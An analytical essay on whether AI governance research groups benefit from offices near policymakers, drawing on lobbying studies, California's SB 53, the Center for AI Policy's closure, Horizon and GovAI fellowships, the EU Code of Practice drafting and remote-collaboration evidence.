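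Being nearby helps more with this second kind of help. A finished memo can be sent from anywhere, but an amendment may need several rounds of changes in a day. Some offices are also more willing than others to shift staff time, and Hall and Deardorff presume that only lobbyists with close, recurring relationships could tell which.

The theory also explains why offices give time to groups that have no money or voters to offer. A research group can still save an aide a week of reading. Hall and Deardorff mention think tanks such as the Cato Institute, which legislative offices regularly call to testify and sometimes seek out.

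The model predicts, however, that this help will go to strong allies, especially those with more power, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. Undecided legislators will get little. A group with findings that ought to change minds may therefore deliver them mostly to people who already agree. Analysis that counts against an ally's bill doesn't help the ally, and a group that depends on that office for access has a reason to soften it. This is a bigger problem for researchers, whose value depends on their willingness to report inconvenient findings, than for lobbyists, who want a particular outcome anyway.

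### From a governor's request to a California law

Research made its way into California's law on frontier AI, and the dates are fairly well documented. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and turned to outside experts for advice on an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the work. They published a draft on March 18, 2025, took comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. They favored more transparency from developers, a system for reporting serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more outside checking of safety claims.

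State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and public computing resources. In early July, about three weeks after the final report, he expanded it to require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and he presented the changes as based on the report. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after his veto.

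It is harder to say how much of the law came from the research. The whistleblower provisions were in the bill before the draft report appeared, so they cannot have come from it. The duties on transparency and incidents are more likely to have come from the report, but SB 1047 had contained similar ideas. Wiener also had a political reason to credit the report, because the governor had requested it and crediting it made a second veto more awkward. Advocates were involved too, including the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill. Some of the experts' advice was left out of the law. A July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

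None of the three leaders was based in Sacramento, where the legislature sits. They didn't need to be, because the governor had asked them the question and was waiting for the answer. Their reputations substituted for the regular contact that is meant to help researchers whom officials don't yet know. Most groups never receive such a request, so the case is better evidence for the value of relationships and timing than for or against having an office nearby.

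### After officials adopt a text

80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas, and gives the US opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. A rule written for today's AI models could similarly go out of date. A researcher who stays in contact with the responsible agency may notice the problem sooner and know whom to tell.

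However, the people who implement a law are often not the people who wrote it, and they may not trust a researcher whom the drafters trust. A researcher who has spent two years getting to know Senate aides may know nobody at the Department of Commerce. In California, developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which had no part in drafting SB 53. This is less of a problem in Brussels, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act.

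Outsiders also have less to offer at this stage. They can comment on a draft rule or explain a technical point, but agencies settle many disputes among themselves, and a researcher may need a government job to be involved. This work can also be hard to fund, because an accepted amendment looks better in a grant report than another year of calls with an agency.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

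The Center for AI Policy's record supports the view that a presence in Washington is not enough. The center existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and its main proposal was a licensing regime with independent auditors. In two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, about four a week, and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Congress did not adopt the licensing proposal, and the center ran out of money in 2025.

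*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former employee of the center, concedes that nobody really knows what difference the center made. The clearest successes are three cases in which congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more powers. The center also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., who later wrote to AI executives in language that echoed its candidate survey. The edits are decent evidence that the center influenced drafts, though drafts may not become law. The letter is weaker evidence because similar phrases were in wide use.

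Defenders of proximity can reply that the center failed for other reasons. It lacked money, which the former employee attributes partly to funders setting too high a bar for advocacy and partly to the center's own mistakes. It hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding team members left early. Several people familiar with the funding told the author that these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. A research group with the same weaknesses would probably have struggled in any city.

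They can also say that two years was too short, because relationships produce results when a crisis or a new majority creates an opening, and the center closed before one came. Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for future advocates to make progress, although he was asking for donations at the time. The argument has some merit, but it could excuse any lack of results. The absence of a law doesn't settle much either. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in those years, so groups that stayed away from Washington had no such success.

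Hall and Deardorff's theory that help works when an office already wants to do something is a more useful explanation. Few offices seem to have wanted a licensing regime, and all three accepted edits were to bills that offices were already drafting. If that is the pattern, the center's meetings were most productive when it found allied offices with their own draft bills, and a hundred more meetings about licensing might have achieved little. A research group that offers analysis on several possible policies would have more chances to find such an office than an advocate with one ambitious proposal.

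Some funders had a different worry, that each new group takes up staff time a better one could have used. The former employee thinks groups with the same goal compete only mildly, and mentions that Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after attending one of the center's, but one legislator is weak evidence. If the funders are even partly right, competition for staff time is one reason later groups in Washington would add less than the first.

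### Whether closeness favors short-term questions

Another objection is that officials mostly ask about immediate problems. 80,000 Hours warns that White House staff constantly react to headlines and crises, so they struggle to focus on long-term priorities. A researcher who spends the week answering their questions may come to neglect the long term too. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests a similar problem, since it implies that legislators most welcome help with things they already plan to do.

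The Center for AI Policy, for example, was concerned with catastrophic risk, but it held briefings on AI in education and the workforce and published reports on misinformation and music. Its 2025 plan concentrated on measures more likely to pass than licensing, such as whistleblower protection and cybersecurity. This may have been sensible, since a staffer who comes to a briefing on schools might become interested in larger risks. But it took time away from the more ambitious work. After the center closed, the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing legislation of that kind.

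One reply is that answers to short-term questions can have lasting effects. The former employee estimates that, on average, fewer than one law is fully repealed per Congress, so a definition that an aide needs by Friday could apply to AI developers for decades. This is a good reason to answer the aide, but it doesn't help with questions that no aide is asking yet, such as what to do about capabilities that models don't yet have.

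A group can also divide the work, with some staff taking calls from officials and others working on projects nobody has requested. That is much easier for a group of GovAI's size than for one with five people, where one urgent request can occupy everyone. Moving away from the capital would reduce interruptions, but it would not by itself make researchers think further ahead, because they can follow the news or their funders' latest interest from anywhere. Funding may matter more than location. A group that depends on short agency contracts has to answer the agencies' questions, while one with several years of promised funding, as CFG had when it started, can turn some of them down.

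## How people move between research groups and government

Someone who has worked in an agency or a congressional office knows which officials handle AI, and those officials have already decided whether to trust that person. A research group can gain contacts in government by sending its own staff to work there temporarily or by hiring people who are leaving. Most of these government jobs require living near the host office, but the research group can be somewhere else.

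### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Fellowship is one of the main ways AI specialists enter government in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains fellows and then pays their salaries while they work full-time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 cohort. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, then meet policy specialists over a weekend in Washington. They approach possible hosts in April and May, with introductions from Horizon, and usually start work in the summer. Fellows with at least three years of experience or a PhD earn $130,000 for a 12-month placement. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000, stay for six months and can only go to think tanks. Both groups may be able to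 renew for a second term. Fellows in a new senior tier earn $190,000 or more.

Applications closed in August 2026, so a fellow may wait almost a year to start, which is too slow for someone who wants to help with a bill already before Congress. Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, links this fellowship to the security implications of the latest models.

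Horizon fellows must live in the Washington area during their placement. According to Opportunity Desk (2025), which listed the previous year's terms, Horizon accepts permanent residents but can't sponsor work visas, and fellows who aren't citizens may be ineligible for jobs that need a security clearance. For comparison, in marine policy, NOAA Sea Grant's *Knauss 2026 Fellowship Key Talking Points for Applicants* (2024) warns foreign nationals that they may lose access to as many as half of the positions, and dual citizens and permanent residents up to 30%. The share could well be higher for AI jobs in defense. A London group with international staff therefore can't count on placing them in US agencies.

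TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists in the offices of members of Congress. It also ran an AI safety fellowship in executive agencies, which it described as a one-time stopgap. The fellowship was meant to show agencies what a temporary expert could do, so that they would be more willing to create a permanent job.

### Secondments, temporary appointments and permanent jobs

A secondment is a temporary posting during which a researcher keeps their job at their home organization. GovAI has seconded staff, part-time or full-time, to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization in Paris. In 2024, GovAI also had people seconded to UK AISI and began hosting two secondees to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. Markus Anderljung was GovAI's deputy director before his secondment to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates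 the British government's work, and he later returned to run GovAI's policy and research.

The closest American equivalent is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a federally funded research center or certain nonprofits for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. A nonprofit must first get an agency to certify it as eligible, which is easier for a group that advises governments than for one that campaigns. CSET could use this route as part of Georgetown University, but a new think tank would need that certification first. The act does not cover jobs in the offices of members of Congress.

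Governments can also hire researchers directly. Pay is a common obstacle, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that UK AISI has exemptions from the usual civil service pay limits. US agencies normally require citizenship, while congressional offices can also employ some permanent residents. The European Commission generally hires EU citizens.

| Route | Who pays | Length | Where the person lives | Citizenship and clearance |
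|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon | 6 or 12 months, possibly renewed | Washington area | Right to work in the US; some jobs need clearance |
| TechCongress | TechCongress | Usually about a year | Washington | At least the right to work in the US |
| UK secondment | Home employer, host or both | Negotiated | Usually near the host | Host's nationality and vetting rules |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home employer, agency or both | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency; often citizenship |
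| US agency job | Government | Permanent or fixed-term | Depends on the job | Normally citizenship; some jobs need clearance |
| Congressional job | Congress | No fixed term | Usually Washington for policy staff | Citizens and some permanent residents |

Researchers who can't get a US government job may still be able to work for a US think tank, which is one reason fellowships place people in both.

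### How many people move, and where they go

More than 80 Horizon fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022, according to *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far. The figure of 150 that sometimes appears counts people helped into emerging technology policy by any of Horizon's programs. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* takes that figure from Horizon's review of 2025.

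Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship. An earlier profile, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100%, but there were fewer alumni then. Both figures include people who chose policy work before they applied, so they overstate the fellowship's effect. Neither figure separates alumni in government from those at think tanks.

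GovAI's fellows spend three months on a research project at GovAI and then look for work. GovAI found that about 60% of its alumni were in a longer-term AI governance role a year after finishing. This figure isn't directly comparable with Horizon's 90%, because the fields differ and GovAI measured at a fixed point after the fellowship.

Most of GovAI's fellows still go to London. GovAI hosted more than 60 people there in two cohorts in 2025, several times as many as in Washington, and planned to host around 100 across the two cities in 2026. It also hosts Research Scholars for a year, with 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

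| | Government and international bodies | Think tanks and nonprofits | AI companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 fellows | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 fellows | UK AISI | Foundation for American Innovation, LawAI, SafeAI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |
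| Research Scholars, both years | EU AI Office, UK AISI | Demos, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |

GovAI chose which examples to publish and didn't include the number of people who went to each destination. The examples still show that the same training leads to jobs with both officials and developers. Some moves are also temporary. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine programs including GovAI's, found that over 10% went on to another fellowship.

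GovAI's course for US policy staff instead brings officials to researchers. It lasts 12 weeks and takes about five hours a week, including a two-hour evening session, so it can reach officials who would not leave their jobs for a year. It is free and open to congressional and executive branch staff as well as think tank researchers. Three cohorts had finished by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. Participants can attend remotely or at GovAI's office near Dupont Circle, but GovAI gives preference to people in the Washington area, presumably because it expects them to get more out of meeting one another.

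### How long a connection lasts

The best evidence on what former staff gain from their connections comes from lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, comparing each lobbyist's revenue before and after that senator left office. If clients were paying only for knowledge of policy and procedure, the senator's departure should have made little difference, since the lobbyist still had that knowledge.

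The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average when the senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had more seniority or sat on more powerful committees. This is strong evidence that clients were paying partly for access to a particular person. Being in Washington did not protect the lobbyists from losing that part of their income.

The result probably applies best to a former congressional fellow who returns to a think tank, because the fellow has a similar tie to one office, though usually after a year or two rather than a long career. It applies less well to a researcher who has only briefed an office, because that connection was weaker. Contacts among career civil servants may last longer, since those officials don't lose their jobs in elections.

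Also, revenue measures what clients will pay rather than how much lobbyists influence policy. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, perhaps because they had other contacts as well as expertise. A researcher's knowledge of how a committee drafts a bill would likewise still be useful after a senator retired. The study is a good reason for a group to have contacts in several offices and both parties, but it offers little evidence on whether the group should have its own office in Washington.

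### Whether donors gain too much influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows in key Senate offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. It described Horizon as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, and said the fellows were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Critics feared that a network focused on long-term risks would distract from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. The same month, Semafor's reporter similarly argued that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside the groups most worried about AI displacing humans.

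Open Philanthropy had supported 15 people in similar placements under its own fellowship, and its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also funded Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About $11.8 million of that, or roughly 40%, came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Another $17.4 million came through three charities that manage money for other donors, so the couple's full share could be much higher.

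Few congressional aides work on AI, so even a handful of fellows could have a noticeable effect, though eighty over several years is few next to the thousands of people who work in Congress. Paying a fellow's salary is also almost literally a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense. An office that gets an AI specialist for free will probably do more on AI, and the donor has helped decide what kind of specialist is available.

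Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a funding directory. It also lets the host alone supervise and direct a fellow's work. This is fairly good evidence against the charge that donors control what fellows do each day, since a senator's office can give a fellow other work or decline to take one. It does less to address the worry about fellows' outlook, because Horizon still selects them and designs their training.

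Refusing corporate money doesn't remove every connection with industry. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. According to Transformer, some critics think technology fellowships in general are too often linked to the industry. This complaint is separate from Politico's, and a fellowship could address only one of them.

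Programs with other political outlooks have since become easier to find. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for staff from Congress and the administration. It also worked with Horizon on a 2026 workshop, and past workshop participants have joined both organizations' fellowships (Harvard, *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop*, 2026). R Street, a free-market think tank, teaches congressional staff in its own program and promises an approach that maximizes "innovation and safety" (*Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*). Staff therefore now have more views to choose from than Politico's story suggests. But most of these newer programs train people who already have government jobs, and they don't necessarily change who fills the donor-funded placements.

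Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly supports privately funded fellowships but told Transformer that Congress could hire the experts itself. Congress used to have more of its own experts, including those at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in the 1990s. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019, though Kosar doesn't consider it a full replacement for the closed office. A modern equivalent of that office would cost nearly $100 million a year, by one estimate.

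Until Congress pays for that, ending the fellowships would still leave its staff open to outside influence. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million. Company briefings already fill some of the gap in expertise and would probably fill more if the fellows left.

### Whether job prospects soften research

A researcher who hopes to join an agency has a reason not to embarrass it. Even if nobody asks them to, they might choose a less awkward topic or leave the harshest conclusion out of a summary. Groups that measure their success by how many alumni enter government could encourage this without meaning to.

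There is little direct evidence on how often AI governance researchers hold back criticism of government to protect their chances of working there. The incentive to do so depends on the job. A political appointee usually has to be acceptable to a particular administration, so public criticism of its policies could hurt a candidate's chances. A civil service team hiring someone to test models may care more about competence, and a critical but accurate paper could help an applicant.

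Secondments reduce the problem somewhat because the researcher has a job to return to, but the home organization may still want the agency to accept another secondee next year. A group can also publish its criticisms of an agency before its staff apply for jobs there, or have someone who doesn't want a government job review its work.

Researchers who move to San Francisco would still have a reason to avoid criticizing potential employers. AI developers also hire governance researchers, as GovAI's alumni lists show, and often pay more than governments do. A researcher there may be freer to criticize the Department of Commerce but more careful about criticizing Anthropic or OpenAI.

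## Whether visits and video calls can replace an office in the capital

Someone who has worked in a ministry or a Senate office can move away and still phone former colleagues. A research group could likewise rely on calls, planned trips and written comments, and put the money it saves on rent into more research. How well this works depends on how much people lose by meeting only occasionally, and the best evidence on that comes from other fields.

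### What one briefing can do

In October and November 2016, newly elected mayors from across Brazil traveled to Brasília for a convention held by the national association of municipalities. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which tell taxpayers when a payment is due and what may happen if they miss it. Another 937 mayors got no invitation. A local instructor presented studies of how well the letters work, took questions and handed out a short brief.

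About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used such letters. Because keen mayors were more likely to attend, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who didn't come. They estimated that a mayor's attendance made the municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. Among municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% used them. The estimate's standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

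If a single session can change policy more than a year later, a researcher who flies in for the right event may not need an office. The researchers from foreign universities did not attend the session. Invited mayors who skipped it were later emailed a link to the brief, and few clicked on it. This fits the idea that people give a meeting more attention than an email, although those mayors had already shown little interest.

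Reminder letters, however, are cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without much help. A rule for frontier developers costs powerful companies money and usually needs a majority in a legislature. The mayors also trusted the association that hosted the session. A visiting AI researcher would need a similar host, perhaps a think tank in Washington that already knows whom to invite. Visits may therefore work well for one group partly because another group has an office in Washington.

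### What happens when travel gets easier

A single briefing also can't show how distance affects a relationship that lasts for years. Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, studied American manufacturers with factories away from their headquarters. Companies choose these locations for many reasons, so he looked at what happened when airlines opened new routes. For example, a company in Boston with a factory in Memphis had no direct flight between them until Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis in 1986.

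Giroud compared 10,533 factories that became quicker to reach with factories that did not, or had not yet done so. Investment in the first group rose by 8% to 9% and productivity by 1.3% to 1.4%. The effect on investment took about a year to become large and was statistically significant only when the round trip became at least two hours shorter.

Managers could already phone these factories and make less convenient trips to them, so neither was evidently a perfect substitute for easy visits. A group that moved from San Francisco to Washington would save far more than two hours, since the flight takes about five hours each way. GovAI's move from Oxford to London saved about two hours per round trip. But the threshold for factories may not apply to think tanks. Headquarters also controls a factory's budget and can replace its manager, so the manager has reasons to respond to a visit from headquarters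 that an official doesn't have when a researcher visits.

The effect also shrank over time. New routes raised investment by about 13% before 1986, 10% over the following decade and 5% after 1995. Giroud links the decline to better remote communication, such as the internet and video conferencing. His data end in 2005, before video calls became routine in most offices, so distance may matter even less today. It probably still matters, especially for busy people. The effect was about twice as large in companies with few headquarters staff per factory, and a small research group with one person covering all of Congress is similarly short of time.

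Cheaper travel can increase collaboration even when the trip is no faster. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) followed 758 pairs of American chemists at different universities as Southwest, a low-cost airline, began flying between their cities. Fares fell by 17% to 19%, while the distance flown and the share of direct flights barely changed. The number of papers the pairs wrote together rose by an estimated 30% to 110%. Each pair had been writing only about 0.1 joint papers a year, so even a 110% increase is roughly one extra paper per pair per decade.

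The increase was larger for pairs who worked together both before and after the airline arrived, which suggests that cheap visits are particularly good for maintaining existing relationships. If this holds for officials too, a researcher could spend a year or two in a capital on a fellowship, then move away and keep up the contacts with regular trips. A group that saved money on an office would still need to fund that travel.

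Mathematicians also wrote more papers together, but their estimated increase was about 28%, compared with about 66% for chemists. Mathematicians rarely need one another's laboratories, so they are probably the better comparison for people who write policy papers. But two scientists who write a paper together both get credit for it and want to find time for the work, whereas an aide who helps a researcher understand a bill gets no such reward and may not return the researcher's call.

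### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

People from many countries helped draft the EU's AI Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025, mostly online. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. The five chairs had posts in Alicante, Frankfurt, Vienna, Montreal and Stanford. The eight vice-chairs included researchers at Stanford, Ottawa, Oxford, Cambridge and a think tank in Berlin, as well as GovAI's Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the group on how developers should govern serious risks internally.

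None of these institutions is in Brussels. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the leaders' international expertise beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A post far from Brussels may therefore have helped some candidates. But knowing the EU institutions was still an asset. Marietje Schaake, the chair from Stanford, had been a member of that parliament for ten years.

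Other people could also take part remotely. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an opening session with nearly 1,000 participants, followed by three rounds of working group meetings, all virtual. People could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The January 2025 round had a meeting every day from Monday to Friday. A researcher in Madrid could attend as easily as one in Brussels, but attending from California was harder because a 10 a.m. meeting in Brussels starts at 1 a.m. there.

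An equal chance to comment did not guarantee much attention. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. Comments closed on November 28, and the second draft came out three weeks later. If the 13 experts had divided the submissions equally, each would have had about 27 to read while also rewriting the text. A short conversation with one of them would probably have been more useful than another long submission, but the experts lived in so many places that moving to Brussels was not an obvious way to arrange one.

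Developers had an extra channel because the chairs held separate workshops for companies that provide general-purpose models, to which the Code would apply. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* makes the opposite complaint, that developers were only about 4% of the participants and deserved a larger role. Both complaints could be fair, since a small minority can still have the best access.

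It is less clear that the companies' advantage came from being in Brussels. Developers could join the workshops without an office there, and think tanks could not join even if they had one. The Brussels-based European Writers' Council was among the participants who complained that the procedure favored the AI industry (*EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025)). Companies also lobbied in writing, which they could do from anywhere. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". But the largest developers also employ lobbyists in Brussels who can see Commission officials between scheduled meetings, and none of these accounts separates the advantage of having lobbyists there from the advantage of being admitted to the workshops.

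Researchers in Brussels probably gained most from contact outside the working groups. In November and December 2024, the chairs presented their work to representatives of the member states and to a group in the European Parliament. A researcher who knew some of those people could have suggested questions beforehand or asked afterward what had worried them. There is no public record of how often this happened or whether it changed the text.

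The Code is also an unusually favorable case for remote work, because the Commission published each draft and set deadlines for comments. Negotiators settled the AI Act itself in closed talks in Brussels in December 2023, which ran for more than 30 hours and gave outsiders no formal way to comment. Anyone hoping to help during those talks needed to know a negotiator well enough to get a message answered, and that relationship would have been easier to build in Brussels.

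### How *AI 2027* reached the vice president

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and humans may lose control of them. They wrote it largely in Berkeley, where Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has its office. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, which is attention that many think tanks near the White House would like for their own reports.

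Several things helped the scenario reach Washington without an office there. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and risked losing his equity by refusing to promise not to criticize the company, which made his warnings more credible. He had also written a 2021 forecast that many readers thought had held up well. Alexander was a blogger with a large following in the technology industry. The scenario was a story with dates and characters, so people who would never read a policy memo could enjoy it. The *New York Times* wrote about it when it came out, and Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo shortly before speaking to Vance.

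Some of this favors being near the labs. Kokotajlo's reputation came partly from having worked inside one, and a researcher who had spent those years in Washington would have lacked it. One of his coauthors, Thomas Larsen, had Washington experience as a founder of the Center for AI Policy. The center held many meetings with congressional staffers, but none is nearly as famous as Vance's remark.

However, people remember *AI 2027* because it succeeded. Nobody tracks the reports written in Berkeley that no one in the White House opened, so one success is very weak evidence of the next group's chances. The scenario might also have done as well, or better, if its authors had lived in Washington. There is little sign that reading it changed what Vance did. In the same interview, he said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might not pause too.

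A widely read publication is most useful for getting politicians to take an issue seriously. It is less useful once an aide has started drafting and wants to know who should pay for an audit or how to define an incident. Its authors can answer such questions by phone, but only if the aide thinks to call them.

### Testifying by video

Congressional rules still favor witnesses who can appear in person. House committees expect witnesses to be in the room, and they let people from outside government testify by video only as an exception. The Senate lets its committees decide, and some have heard witnesses by video since the pandemic. The House votes on its rules at the start of each Congress, so the new majority could relax or tighten them in January.

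The British Parliament is more flexible. Its select committees, which examine government policy, regularly question witnesses by video, and anyone can respond in writing to a committee's call for evidence. European Parliament committees have also heard invited experts by video.

These rules probably matter less than they seem to. Congressional committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, which is enough time to book a flight, and most researchers testify rarely if at all. Getting invited is the difficult part, because committee staff choose many of the witnesses and are more likely to think of people they have already spoken to. A researcher in London who knows the staff has a better chance of testifying than one in Washington who doesn't.

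### Work that still favors living nearby

Classified briefings are the clearest case where an ordinary video call won't do. Participants need a security clearance and have to meet in an approved secure room. Some of these rooms are outside Washington, including at the national laboratory in Livermore, near San Francisco, but a small research group is unlikely to have access to one. The clearance is the bigger obstacle for most governance researchers, wherever they live. Researchers who have one can fly in for briefings twice a year, but having to attend every week is a good reason to live nearby.

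Remote researchers can meet some short-notice requests but not others. If an aide needs comments on an amendment by the end of the day, a phone call and a shared document will often be enough, though the time difference can cause more trouble than the distance. When a researcher in San Francisco starts work at 9 a.m., it is already noon in Washington, and a researcher in London who stops at 6 p.m. is unavailable from 1 p.m. Washington time. London is only an hour behind Brussels, so answering questions about EU law from London is much easier. But if the aide wants someone to explain the amendment to colleagues in person that afternoon, only someone already in the city can do it.

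Informal invitations are probably the hardest thing to replace. A researcher who spends one week a month in Washington can, with some planning, fit most of the meetings that can wait into that week. If the others come up at random, the researcher will be in town for only about a quarter of them. That share may fall over time, because people stop inviting someone who usually has to say no.

Visitors can improve these odds by choosing their weeks well. Members of Congress spend many weeks of the year in their home districts, and the European Parliament moves to Strasbourg for a few days most months, so even residents can't always see legislators. But staff and civil servants are in the capital more consistently, and they are the people researchers most often need to know.

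A group can also keep one or two people in the capital while everyone else works elsewhere. This costs much less than moving the whole group, and those people can accept the invitations that visitors miss. They need to understand the research well enough to answer questions on the spot, because an official who hears "I'll ask my colleagues" too often will start calling the colleagues directly or go to another organization. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the only person in Washington takes a government job, the group may have to start again with someone nobody there knows.

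## What governance research needs from AI developers

A group that keeps only one or two people in the capital could put everyone else in San Francisco. Whether they would do better work there depends on how much they need facts that only AI developers have. Research on laws, export rules and the history of regulation needs almost none, because its sources are largely public, but research on safety frameworks, audits, incidents and the use of AI inside the labs eventually depends on information that companies keep private.

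### Research that can rely on public material

People who design laws can usually work from published documents. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper by GovAI researchers, traced the development of British AI policy and proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI. White papers, speeches and consultation responses record most of that history. A better contact at OpenAI would probably have added little, but a contact in the British government might have explained why ministers dropped an idea.

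Comparisons between institutions can also draw on evidence from outside AI developers. A 2025 GovAI paper describes regulatory supervision, in which officials monitor a company continuously rather than waiting for it to break a rule, as a potentially good way to manage risks from frontier developers. Governments already supervise banks, so much of the evidence on how supervision works comes from outside the AI industry. *Position*, an older paper, compared American, European and Chinese policy documents. It noted that the EU and the United States both wanted developers to report large training runs, though governments had no way to verify that a run was taking place.

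Export policy depends on facts about companies, mostly ones other than AI labs. In 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, published a report on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. The report projected that ending tool exports now could leave China making about 100 times fewer AI chips than the United States by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. The center's founder, Saif Khan, says some of the most productive recent policy research has come from understanding the physical supply chain. Toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands know the most about DUV machines, so a researcher seeking industry contacts on this subject would do better in the Netherlands than in San Francisco.

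Public data can still be insufficient. In December 2025, Amelia Michael of GovAI compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found that the totals were similar. Nobody had built one that large in the Emirates, so she treated the estimates as provisional. Her model also left out differences in how long it takes to connect large sites to the grid. Utilities and builders probably know more about this than people who train models.

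### Research that needs facts from inside companies

Research on AI developers can start from what they publish. In 2025, GovAI researchers analyzed companies' safety policies and raised concerns about provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a model. They needed only the published policies for this analysis, but to learn whether a company had ever used such a provision, they would have needed internal records or an employee willing to talk.

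Audits are harder to do from public material. Another GovAI paper from 2025 sets out how independent reviewers could check whether a company follows its safety framework. Designing such a review requires little private information, but carrying one out requires a lot. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, with the company's cooperation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

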